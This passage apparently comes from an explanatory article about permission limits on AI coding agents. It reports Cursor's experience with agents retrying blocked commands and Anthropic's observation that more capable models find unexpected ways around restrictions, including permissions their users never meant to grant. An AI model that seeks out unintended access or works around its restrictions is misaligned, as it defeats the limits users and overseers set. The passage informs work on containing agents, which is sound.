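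Betts and colleagues found that agents need clear information about their limits. At first, Cursor's agents often repeated a blocked command unchanged. Cursor then began telling them which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, suggesting that they ask for more access. The agents recovered much better and their scores on an internal benchmark improved significantly, though Cursor doesn't say by how much. Some of this adaptation shifts work to the user, who has to answer another request.

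More capable models can also be harder to contain. Anthropic reports that they make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. The skill that helps a model finish a task when a package is missing can also help it find a permission that its user never meant to grant.

Models also can't use code to replace a permission that the task requires. However well an agent programs, it can't email a supplier without some way to send email. In the coding job, the agent could write the PDF export itself instead of downloading a package. It would then need no network access, but the firm would have more code that nobody had read, in place of a package that other companies already use and test.
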